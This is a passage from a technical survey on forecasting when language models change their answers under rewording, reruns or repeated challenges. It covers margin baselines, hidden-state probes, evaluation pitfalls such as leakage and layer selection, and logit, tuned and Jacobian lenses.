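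| Predictor | Rerun consistency, OLMo-3-7B-Think | Rerun consistency, Qwen3.5-2B | Counterfactual sensitivity, OLMo-3-7B-Think | Counterfactual sensitivity, Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.571 | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.267 | 0.690 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.224 | 0.672 | 0.417 |
| Single-location probe | 0.129 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.016 |

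The forecaster's lead varies greatly between tasks. In predicting OLMo's rerun consistency on claims about Wikipedia evidence, Claude scored 0.607, slightly above the forecaster's 0.580, and the log-probability of the answer scored 0.495. On logic problems, the forecaster scored 0.627 and Claude 0.069. All of them did poorly on mathematics problems, where the forecaster scored 0.140. Output scores can therefore be a serious baseline for some reasoning tasks.

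Much of the forecaster's signal came from the reasoning. A version that saw only the prompt, which is the closest to a one-prompt forecast made before the model answers, reached 0.348 on rerun consistency. Training only a small output component on the original model's unchanged hidden states gave 0.475, which suggests those states contain useful information but adapting the whole network extracts more of it.

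Rerun consistency and counterfactual sensitivity both differ from paraphrase flips. Tests of rerun consistency keep the wording fixed and vary only the random sampling, so a model could give the same answer on every rerun and still change it for another wording. Tests of counterfactual sensitivity remove information from the prompt, which can change the correct answer. The same method could train a forecaster of flips if the experimenter ran the model on verified paraphrases and used the share of changed answers as the label, but the correlations in the table don't show how accurate that forecaster would be.

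### When a forecast pays for itself

Checking a question directly with $k$ paraphrases takes $k$ extra runs. A forecast that costs the equivalent of $c$ runs, and then sends a share $f$ of the questions for checking, takes $c + fk$ extra runs per question. It is cheaper when

$$c < (1-f)k.$$

$c$ is almost zero for the margin. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that withholding the 20% of answers with the highest entropy reduced the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. Among 1,000 questions, that means about 121 flips, 46 of them among the 800 low-entropy questions and 75 among the 200 high-entropy ones. Running five paraphrases for only those 200 would find 62% of the flips with a fifth of the extra runs needed to check every question. Checking 200 random questions would find about 24 flips with the same number of runs.

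A trained forecaster that also flags 200 questions would save no runs compared with flagging by the margin. It is worth building only if it finds more than 75 of the flips, or finds 75 by flagging fewer questions. It also needs labels, and labelling 4,500 questions in six wordings each, for example, would take 27,000 runs. If the forecaster then replaced checking every question and saved four runs per question, it would make up for those runs after 6,750 questions.

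A forecaster can need more labels to handle a new type of question. When Levy and colleagues tested the forecaster on a dataset left out of its training, its correlation for rerun consistency was between 0.005 and 0.242. Further training on the new dataset raised the range to 0.193 to 0.539.

How much computation a forecast saves also depends on the length of the answer. A reasoning model generates its reply one token at a time, and the replies in this study could run to 8,000 tokens. The forecaster read a finished reply in one pass and used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation of the commercial models. A forecast saves much less for one-word answers, because a paraphrase also needs only one pass. An internal method that requires a second pass takes about as much computation as running one paraphrase, which would give an actual answer instead of a prediction.

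Direct checking covers only the paraphrases that someone has written. If 10% of all reasonable wordings would flip an answer, five wordings chosen at random would include none of these 59% of the time. Concluding from a few paraphrases that an answer is stable is therefore also a forecast about the wordings that users will choose.

### When a provider returns only text

Some commercial services don't give access to hidden states but do return a list of the most likely tokens with their log-probabilities. The margin can be computed from these, because the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" equals the difference between their logits. If the list is too short to include both words, the margin is unavailable.

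A user who sees only the text can estimate the margin by sampling, but the estimate is imprecise. If 14 of 20 replies are yes, the estimated probability of yes is 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.85. Asking the model to state its confidence is even less informative. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested this on six sets of tasks in *Is This Your Final Answer?* and found AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.54, averaged over 16 models, for separating right from wrong answers.

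A proposed measure called cross-contextual consistency, or C3, needs only text. A language model writes neutral sentences related to a question's topic, and the user puts each one before the unchanged question. For example, a general remark that artists can release records in any year precedes a question about a particular singer's record. The user collects 30 replies to the original prompt and 30 to the prompts with added sentences, then compares the two sets.

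For yes/no questions, their formula reduces to

$$C3 = 1 - (p - q)^2,$$

apart from sampling error, where $p$ is the share of yes replies to the original and $q$ is the share with the added sentences. If the share drops from 0.55 to 0.45, the most common answer flips but C3 is still 0.99. If it drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the most common answer stays the same and C3 falls to 0.84. C3 also pools all the added sentences, so a context that pushes towards yes can cancel one that pushes towards no. Anyone interested in flips should compare the most common answer in each context instead of relying on the score.

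Wu and colleagues tested how well C3 predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether it will flip. On SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.823, compared with 0.792 for agreement among repeated replies to one prompt and 0.773 for agreement across paraphrases. C3 had the highest average on all six sets of tasks, but its lead was often small and did not hold for every model. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, for example, agreement among repeated replies scored 0.762 and C3 scored 0.742. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing did worse partly because language models sometimes change a question's meaning when they rewrite it, a problem C3 avoids by leaving the question intact.

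C3 needs 60 replies per question, although the results levelled off at about 20 per condition. Asking a question in its original form and in five paraphrases takes six replies. For a user who wants to know whether a yes would become a no, verified paraphrases need fewer replies and test this more directly.

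## Training a probe on hidden states

The experimenter records the language model's hidden states on questions with known flip labels, then trains a probe to estimate the risk of a flip from each state, leaving the language model unchanged. The aim is to find out whether hidden states carry information about flips that the answer margin lacks.

### Recording the hidden states

To predict from a single prompt whether the answer will change, the experimenter runs the original wording once and saves the hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the same position to predict wrong answers. In chat models, this token is usually part of the formatting, such as a marker that opens the model's turn, and is the same for every question, so any difference between two questions' hidden states at that position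 must come from earlier tokens through attention.

Storing the hidden states is rarely a problem. At two bytes per number, the states from all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct take about 200 kilobytes per prompt, so those for 5,000 questions fit in about one gigabyte.

Formatting mistakes are more serious. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes how software inserted Mistral-7B-Instruct's beginning-of-text marker twice. A probe trained on the resulting states had an AUROC of 0.534, barely better than guessing. Removing the extra marker changed both the selected layer and the score. Printing the exact tokens of a few prompts can reveal such mistakes before thousands of states are extracted.

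### Fitting the classifier

The experimenter first standardises the states, by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training questions and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the penalty described below would treat coordinates differently just because of their scale. The probe then computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \tilde{h} + b)}},$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the standardised hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the predicted chance of a flip. Suppose a state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 0.9 and −0.4 and $b = -0.5$. The weighted sum would be $1.08 + 0.20 - 0.50 = 0.78$, and the predicted risk would be 0.69.

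Training finds the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if question $i$ flips and 0 if it doesn't. The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It is essential here because a state from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 3,584 numbers, while a dataset may have only a few hundred questions. With more coordinates than questions, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. A perfect training score is therefore uninformative.

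Flips are often rare, so some experimenters give both classes equal weight in training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a balanced training set for a different label, which is positive for only 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's states and 28% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Balancing makes the predicted risks too high. If the true flip rate is 10%, balancing adds about $\ln 9$, or 2.2, to the weighted sum, which the experimenter can correct by subtracting 2.2 from $b$.

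Yes/no questions pose a further difficulty for linear probes. A probe can easily relearn the signed margin, $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$, but the flip risk depends on the margin's size. No linear function of the signed margin can be high at 0.2 and low at both −3 and +3. Unless some other direction in the state tracks confidence, a linear probe will miss information that the simplest baseline already uses. One solution is to train separate probes for questions answered yes and questions answered no, since within each group a smaller margin always lies in the same direction. Another is to give the probe the absolute margin as an extra input.

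### Keeping the wordings of a question together

With an ungrouped split, a probe can score highly even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 questions in six wordings each, and labels each question "flip" or "stable" by tossing a coin. If a random 80% of the wordings go into training, a test wording has a 99.97% chance of having at least one other wording of the same question in training, because the chance that all five others are in the test set is $0.2^5$. Wordings of the same question are likely to have very similar hidden states, so a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training state would have an AUROC close to 1. With a grouped split, which keeps all six wordings on the same side, its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

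The effect is smaller on real datasets but still large. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers on questions about scientists, with several questions per scientist. When questions about the same scientist could appear in both the training and test sets, the AUROC of a small neural network rose from 0.730 to 0.904 on one dataset and from 0.646 to 0.810 on another. Another method's AUROC rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. The evaluations with and without this overlap also averaged over test sets differently, so leakage may not explain the whole increase. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* attributes inflated results in its earlier versions partly to such leakage.

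Leakage between the training and test sets can also lower a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. A random split put one prompt in the training set and its partner in the test set, so the probe tended to give the partner the wrong label. At layer 8 its accuracy was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when both prompts were kept in the same set. Flip data can have the same structure if each paraphrase has its own label, because two paraphrases of one question may have similar hidden states even when only one changes the answer.

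Leakage made almost no difference in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where AUROCs for detecting corrupted reasoning differed by at most 0.003 between grouped and ungrouped splits. Those probes were almost perfect under either split, so leakage could hardly have raised their scores.

Sometimes a group should include more than one question. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, groups all questions about the same document because separating them raised AUROC by up to 0.03. The equivalent for the X-ray questions in *PSF-Med* would be to group all questions about the same patient.

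### Choosing a layer

A probe's score varies with the layer and with $\lambda$. Reporting the best score from all combinations on the test questions overstates the probe's performance, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose that probes on all 28 layers had a true AUROC of 0.70 and that each measured score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best layer would score about 0.78 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors of every pair of layers, the best would score about 0.725 on average.

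Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied this problem with random data in which the two classes did not differ at all. Any apparent skill at telling them apart was therefore an artefact. They also tested a remedy, nested cross-validation, which works as follows for a flip probe:

1. Divide the questions into five groups, with all wordings of a question in the same group.
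2. Set one group aside for testing.
3. Within the other four, train on three and score the fourth, rotating until each has been the fourth. Do this for every layer and every value of $\lambda$.
4. Retrain the best combination on all four groups and score the test group once.
5. Repeat with each of the other groups as the test group.

With 28 layers and five values of $\lambda$, this takes 2,805 fits of a small classifier and no further runs of the language model. The procedure may select a different layer for each test group, so the final score describes the whole procedure, not any one layer. The experimenter should also use only the training questions to calculate the means and standard deviations for standardising.

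The bias from skipping these steps is sometimes small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best layer's accuracy with that of a layer chosen on other data, and the two differed by only 0.001 to 0.019. But *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* reports that the bias can be significant with fewer than a few hundred examples, and many probe datasets are that small.

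### Physics problems with an irrelevant detail

Mishra and colleagues trained a probe to predict when an irrelevant detail would lower a model's confidence in the correct answer. Their benchmark, DECOY, has 155 families of physics problems. The four prompts in a family differ in only one detail, which never affects the answer. In 35 families, the detail is an irrelevant quantity, such as the temperature of a wall beside a moving object. In 105, it has the same units as the answer but belongs to a separate system, such as the torque on a second, isolated wrench. In the other 15, the prompts give the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW.

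A computer algebra system verifies that the detail is irrelevant. For the first two types, it solves the physical law for the answer and checks that the detail's symbol doesn't appear in the result. For the third type, it proves that the unit conversion is exact.

To label a family, Mishra and colleagues fed the correct answer to the model after each prompt and recorded its log-probability. They took one prompt as the base and calculated

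$$S = \max_j \big[ \ln p(\text{correct} \mid \text{base}) - \ln p(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt } j) \big],$$

where $j$ runs over the other three prompts. A family is sensitive if $S$ is at least 0.5 nats (a nat is the unit of natural log-probability), which means that the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. They fixed this threshold before training any probe.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of the 140 labelled families (50.0%), and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9%). Only 25 families were sensitive for both models. Among irrelevant details with the same units as the answer, the largest effects came from values close to the correct one. In one problem, the correct torque was 6.928 N·m, and changing the irrelevant torque from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m lowered Qwen's log-probability for the correct answer by 10.03 nats.

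The label measures a fall in confidence in the correct answer, which can happen without any change of answer, as in the kinetic-energy problem. In the torque problem, Qwen's answer changed but was wrong every time. Even on the base prompt, Qwen gave the correct answer a probability of about $10^{-20}$, so the label measured changes in the probability of an answer that the model was extremely unlikely to give. DECOY would also label a family stable if the model switched between two wrong answers without any fall in the probability of the correct one.

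The link would be closer for a yes/no question, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A fall of 0.5 nats reduces a probability of 0.80 to 0.49, which flips the answer, but reduces 0.90 to 0.55, which doesn't. DECOY's edits are not paraphrases either; most change a number and leave the wording alone. The families with equivalent units are the most like paraphrases, but the labelled set included only five of them.

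### How well the probe predicted sensitivity

The main test used 135 families, of which 70 were sensitive. Mishra and colleagues trained the probe on 134 families, scored the remaining one, and repeated this for every family. At layer 18, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760 (95% interval 0.675 to 0.838). It averages the hidden states from all four prompts, so it needs four runs. A single-prompt version, which is closer to a forecast made from one prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.747 at layer 16.

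They chose $\lambda$ using only the training data, but they reported layer 18 as the best of 28 layers and did not adjust the interval for choosing among layers. The split by family also leaves some overlap, since 71% of the held-out families belong to a cluster of similar problem templates that also appears in training. The layer choice and the overlap could each make 0.760 too high.

The results for other models are weaker. A probe based on how much the hidden states vary across the four prompts reached 0.703 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. For Llama, the best layer was layer 0, which holds the token vectors before any processing, so Mishra and colleagues don't claim that Llama's internal processing predicts sensitivity.

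They also froze a layer-16 probe for Qwen and tested it on 15 families built after training. Its AUROC was 0.820, but this overstates its skill. Ten of the new families had equivalent units, and eight of those were sensitive. The other five had details with the same units as the answer, and two of those were sensitive. The probe gave the first type mostly high scores and the second mostly low ones. It therefore gained credit for telling the types apart, as a breakdown of the pairs behind the AUROC shows:

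| Sensitive and stable family compared | Pairs | Ordered correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a detail in the answer's units | 6 | 4 | 0.667 |
| Both have equivalent units | 16 | 11 | 0.6875 |
| One of each type | 28 | 26 | 0.929 |
| All pairs | 50 | 41 | 0.820 |

Predicting from each family's type alone would score 0.70 on this test. When both families in a pair were of the same type, the probe ordered 15 of 22 pairs correctly, but 22 pairs are too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

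### Comparing the probe with entropy

Mishra and colleagues compared their probe with other predictors on the same 135 families:

| Predictor | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | Hidden states | 0.766 |
| Sensitivity probe, four prompts | Hidden states | 0.760 |
| Sensitivity probe, one prompt | Hidden states | 0.747 |
| Fitted token entropy | Next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Nine combined measurements | Prompt and output scores | 0.705 |
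| Comparison of two prompts | Two outputs | 0.668 |
| Word classifier | Prompt text | 0.651 |
| Reasoning classifier | Written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Agreement among samples | Repeated answers | 0.537 |
| Language-model judge | Judge's prediction | 0.480 |

Fitted token entropy is a classifier trained on the same labels with entropy as its only input. Mishra and colleagues compared it with the probe using a paired bootstrap. They drew 135 families at random with replacement, calculated both AUROCs on that sample and recorded the difference, then repeated this 10,000 times. Scoring both predictors on the same sample prevents an unusually easy or hard draw from favouring one of them.

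The probe's lead was 0.033, with a 95% interval of −0.074 to +0.141, so the experiment can't establish which predictor is better. Because the interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, excluding zero would take about 1,400 families if the lead stayed at 0.033. Adding hidden states to the nine combined measurements raised their AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain, −0.001 to +0.137, also includes zero.

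At a practical false-alarm rate of 10% among stable families, entropy detected 25 of the 70 sensitive families and the probe detected 20. But the probe's predicted probabilities had a slightly lower mean squared error, 0.204 compared with 0.214 for entropy.

Studies of wrong answers also find that output scores are hard to outperform. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence detected false answers better than probes did for every model with more than 410 million parameters. A flip study should therefore fit its margin baseline on the same training questions as the probe and compare the two with a paired bootstrap that resamples whole questions. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses this design to measure what hidden states add to a combined baseline.

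### Switching off attention heads

A probe can predict sensitivity without showing what causes it. Mishra and colleagues looked for a cause by disabling attention heads, the parallel units that together perform the attention operation in a layer. They chose 20 strongly sensitive families with details in the answer's units, disabled four heads in layer 16 of Qwen and measured the recovery,

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}.$$

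A recovery of 1 removes the fall in confidence. The average was 1.870, so the intervention more than cancelled the fall. If a family had a fall of 4 nats, this recovery would change $S$ to about −3.5, making the correct answer much more probable under the other three prompts than under the base. Capping each recovery at 1 gives an average of 0.969. Head 11 alone produced almost the whole effect, with a recovery of 1.848.

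Several controls tested whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Random changes of equal size gave a recovery of 0.021, and disabling heads in layer 10 gave 0.374. Accuracy on 40 other families went from 0.700 to 0.713, so the intervention did not simply damage the model. Mishra and colleagues also inserted activations from other problems. Recovery was −0.037 with activations from an unrelated family, 0.405 with those from a family with the same answer, and 0.590 with those from a stable family with an irrelevant detail. The last figure is about a third of head 11's effect, so they attribute the other two thirds specifically to sensitivity.

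Disabling the same heads also worked on five new families with an irrelevant quantity, but recovery was below 0.35 on four of the five families with equivalent units. The procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek.

These experiments give good evidence that a small part of Qwen helps cause one kind of confidence drop, but their support for the probe is weaker. When Mishra and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states of 30 stable families, only 37% became sensitive, even at twice the probe's scale. The direction is related to sensitivity but accounts for only part of it.

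### Asking the same question again

A model may also change its answer when a user asks it to reconsider. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice questions and then repeated one of three messages for nine turns: "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% with "Think again", and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 31.5% to 19.1% with "You are wrong". When they repeated the original question to Gemini instead, its accuracy varied by no more than 2.8 percentage points.

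They trained probes to predict whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, would change its answer on the next turn, using its hidden state at the last token as input. Each probe used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum directly to labels of 0 and 1 with the same kind of penalty on large weights. They trained on 80% of the data and used equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

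With "Think again", the score rose from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 3 and then stayed almost constant. With "You are wrong", it never exceeded 0.58. "Are you sure?" produced too few changes to train a probe. The text describes these scores as accuracy, but the figure's caption calls them predicted probabilities of a change, which would not measure how often the probe was right. The scores also lack error bars.

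Even if 0.89 is an accuracy, it may not reflect knowledge of the question. A signal this strong by the third of 26 layers could come from something simple, such as the turn number, if the model changes its answer more often early in the conversation. A classifier trained only on the turn number and the previous answers would test this. Each question also contributes several turns, so all turns from a conversation have to be on the same side of the train/test split.

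Asking again differs from rewording because it puts pressure on a particular answer. "You are wrong" asserts that the previous answer, which is still in the prompt, is incorrect. Even the milder "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers to classification questions, averaged over ten models, in work by Laban and colleagues cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes pressure from a suggested answer in terms similar to margin and shift. The "gap" is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the "push" is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The suggestion shows which answer the push should favour, but a neutral paraphrase doesn't, so a forecaster has to learn the direction of the shift as well as its size.

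He and colleagues also combined the two kinds of change by adding a reworded question after "Think again" or one of the other messages. They estimated the accuracy a model would settle at after many turns as $p_{FT}/(p_{TF} + p_{FT})$, where $p_{TF}$ is the chance per turn that a right answer becomes wrong and $p_{FT}$ is the chance of the reverse. For Gemini on MathQA, this accuracy was 12.0 points below the starting accuracy with the messages alone and 4.0 points below it with rewording added. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because the messages still put pressure on the model. Some rewordings also changed more than the phrasing. In one, Mark's six flower pots became Samantha's six picture frames, although the answer stayed the same.

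### What a successful probe has learned

A probe can predict flips well by recognising hard questions. Models are more likely to be uncertain about these, so their answers may change more easily. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), a probe trained to predict the entropy of a model's answers predicted higher entropy for harder mathematics problems. In DECOY, the correctness probe, trained only to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.766, slightly above the probe trained to predict sensitivity.

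One control removes from the probe's score the part that a correctness probe can explain. This reduced DECOY's AUROC only from 0.760 to 0.738, so the probe seems to use something besides difficulty. A stricter control compares questions of equal difficulty. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) does this for correctness by sampling eight answers to each question and keeping only questions with both right and wrong answers. An any-flip label applies to a whole question, so one question can't supply both a flip and a stable case. Instead, the experimenter can match each question that flips with a stable one that has the same margin and a similar rate of correct answers, then check whether the probe ranks the two correctly.

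A probe can also use topic as a shortcut. If questions about pneumothorax flip more often than questions about fractures, the probe can score well by recognising which finding a question is about. Calculating the AUROC within each topic exposes this, as it did for DECOY's 15 new families. The experimenter can also train on some topics and test on others. A DECOY probe trained on irrelevant quantities scored 0.451 on details with the answer's units, and one trained on those details scored 0.511 on irrelevant quantities. Both scores are close to guessing, which suggests that the probes learned separate signs for each type of problem instead of a general sign of instability.

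Holding out whole areas of physics, such as mechanics, gave a much better AUROC of 0.750. But when Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times, the average AUROC was still 0.734. Completely random labels should give about 0.5. Either the shuffling preserved some of the pattern in the labels or the evaluation had a leak, so the 0.750 is not evidence that the probe works in new areas.

A probe can also predict the labels from wording alone. For example, if most of the unstable questions contain "rule out", the probe only has to detect that phrase. The simplest control is a classifier trained only on word counts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a dataset on which such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.993, so a high probe score there would be little evidence that the probe detects more than wording. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden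 States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for a probe. Another control trains the same probe on an untrained copy of the model with random weights. In *Confidently Wrong*, this control reached 0.625 using only surface features of the text, so the baseline for measuring what the trained model adds is 0.625 rather than 0.5.

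The probe may also be flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this by training probes on made-up tasks that the model's states would not be expected to encode, so only the probe could learn them. They favour probes that do well on the real task and badly on the made-up one. When predicting flips, the experimenter can shuffle the labels between questions and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The average AUROC should then be close to 0.5.

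To test for instability itself, the experimenter can train the probe to predict the standard deviation of the signed margin across a question's paraphrases instead of a flip label. The margin baseline assumes this standard deviation is constant. A probe that could predict it on new topics, without relying on word counts or difficulty, would be using information about rewording that the margin lacks.

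## Reading the answer layer by layer with lenses

Unlike a probe, a lens doesn't need to be trained on flip labels. It applies the step that turns the model's final hidden state into token scores to the hidden states of earlier layers. For a yes/no question, this gives a yes-minus-no score at every layer, so a researcher can follow the answer as it forms.

The last of these scores is the logit margin itself. The earlier scores help predict flips only if two questions with the same final margin can differ in flip risk because of how the model reached that margin. Suppose two questions both have a margin of +0.8, but yes has led since the middle of the model on the first, while no led until the second-to-last layer on the second. The second answer plausibly flips more easily, but the small final margin might already contain all the information useful for predicting a flip.

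### Three lenses

Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state at the last prompt token after layer $\ell$, and let $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ be the model's stored vectors for the two answers. Before comparing a hidden state with these vectors, the model rescales it to a standard size, an operation written here as norm. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, gives the score

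$$m_\ell = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot \text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens gives the score the model would produce if all later layers added nothing to the residual stream. In practice they add a lot, and the early layers may represent the same information in different directions from the late ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the 75 times larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

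Their tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$m_\ell = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text to bring the lens's probabilities over the whole vocabulary as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The targets are the model's own outputs, not correct answers, so training does little to make the lens learn anything that the model hasn't. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each matrix would hold 12.8 million numbers. A lens can sometimes be reused, though. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B that also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B.

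The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here gives the rate at which each number in the final hidden state changes when each number in an earlier hidden state moves slightly. The J-lens averages many of these tables into one matrix per layer,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

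where the average covers 1,000 prompts, all token positions $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ at or after $t$. The score is then

$$m_\ell = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The three lenses can give different answers for the same hidden state. Suppose the state is $(2, 1)$, the difference between the answer vectors is $(1, -1)$, and we ignore the rescaling. The logit lens gives $2 - 1 = +1$, which favours yes. If the tuned lens halves the first number and adds 0.5 to the second, the state becomes $(1, 1.5)$ and the result is −0.5, which favours no. If the J-lens multiplies the two numbers by 0.8 and 0.4, the state becomes $(1.6, 0.4)$ and the result is +1.2, which favours yes. A statement that a model "favoured yes at layer 12" is therefore incomplete without the name of the lens.

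### From a trajectory to a predictor

The table shows invented scores for an eight-layer model. The score ends at +0.8 for the original question and −0.3 for the rewording, so the answer flips from yes to no.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Rewording | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

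These scores give three candidate predictors. The first divergence layer is the earliest layer at which the two wordings favour different answers. The number of sign changes is how often the leading answer switches between layers for one wording. The settling layer is the earliest layer from which the final answer stays ahead through the last layer.

| Predictor | Original | Rewording | Available to a one-prompt forecast |
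|---|---|---|---|
| First divergence layer | 3, from the pair | 3, from the pair | No |
| Sign changes | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Settling layer | 5 | 7 | Yes |

A one-prompt forecaster could use only the original question's three sign changes and the fact that its answer settled at layer 5. It would need labelled examples to learn whether answers with this profile tend to flip.

All three predictors depend on the signs of the scores, so a small error can change them when a score is near zero. The original question's score at layer 4 is −0.1. If the lens is biased towards no by 0.15 at that layer, the corrected score is +0.05. The number of sign changes then falls from three to one, and the settling layer moves from 5 to 2, although the model's computation hasn't changed. A forecaster could avoid this by using the scores themselves, or by counting a change only when the new answer leads by some minimum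 amount.

A lens has a clear advantage over a probe when flip labels are scarce. It reduces the last-token states from all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from about 100,000 numbers to 28, and a classifier with 28 inputs is much less likely to fit a few hundred labels by chance. But a lens discards everything except the lead of one answer over the other, including any sign of instability that doesn't affect that lead.

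### Agreement between layers as a sign of reliability

Researchers used disagreement between layers to detect unreliable answers before anyone applied it to rewording. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, applied the logit lens to true/false questions and measured

$$\text{internal consistency} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_\ell = \hat{y}_L],$$

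where $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the leading answer at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the last layer. This is the share of earlier layers that agree with the final answer. In the invented example, it is 5/7 for the original and 4/7 for the rewording. It needs only one wording and no labels.

They tested two Llama-2 models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B on reading comprehension, coin flips and logic problems, with the models writing out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer typically had lower internal consistency. They then sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and chose the answer by a weighted vote, with more consistent chains counting more. This improved accuracy by 1.8% to 4.9%, depending on the model.

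The same experiment also tried weighting each vote by the gap between the two highest token probabilities, a measure close to the answer margin. This did worse than weighting by internal consistency, which is evidence that layer readings can add information to the output scores, but only for choosing correct answers after written reasoning. The result may not carry over to one-word answers, where the margin is a stronger baseline.

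Xie and colleagues also encountered the bias problem. On one set of logic problems, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. Without correction, that layer would count as agreeing with every "True" and disagreeing with every "False". They adjusted each layer separately so that its readings were balanced between the two answers. This suited their datasets because half of the correct answers were "True". If most answers are no, as they might be for questions about X-ray findings, forcing an even split would create false disagreements. A better target for a flip study is the final layer's share of yes answers, calculated on the training questions only.

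### Where two versions of a problem diverge

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) makes the most detailed use of a lens on reworded questions. It studies cases where a model answers the original question correctly but the altered version incorrectly. The questions are grade-school mathematics problems with numerical answers, so the study does not measure yes/no flips.

They made 677 pairs of problems, each with an original and an altered version. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they reformatted the numbers, turning "$5" into "5 dollars" or "60%" into "60 percent". Three models answered both versions with deterministic decoding. Reformatting the numbers changed answers from right to wrong about twice as often as replacing the names. This happened in 63.1% of the number pairs and 27.3% of the name pairs for Mistral-7B, 43.8% and 23.5% for Llama-3-8B,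 and 39.6% and 18.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

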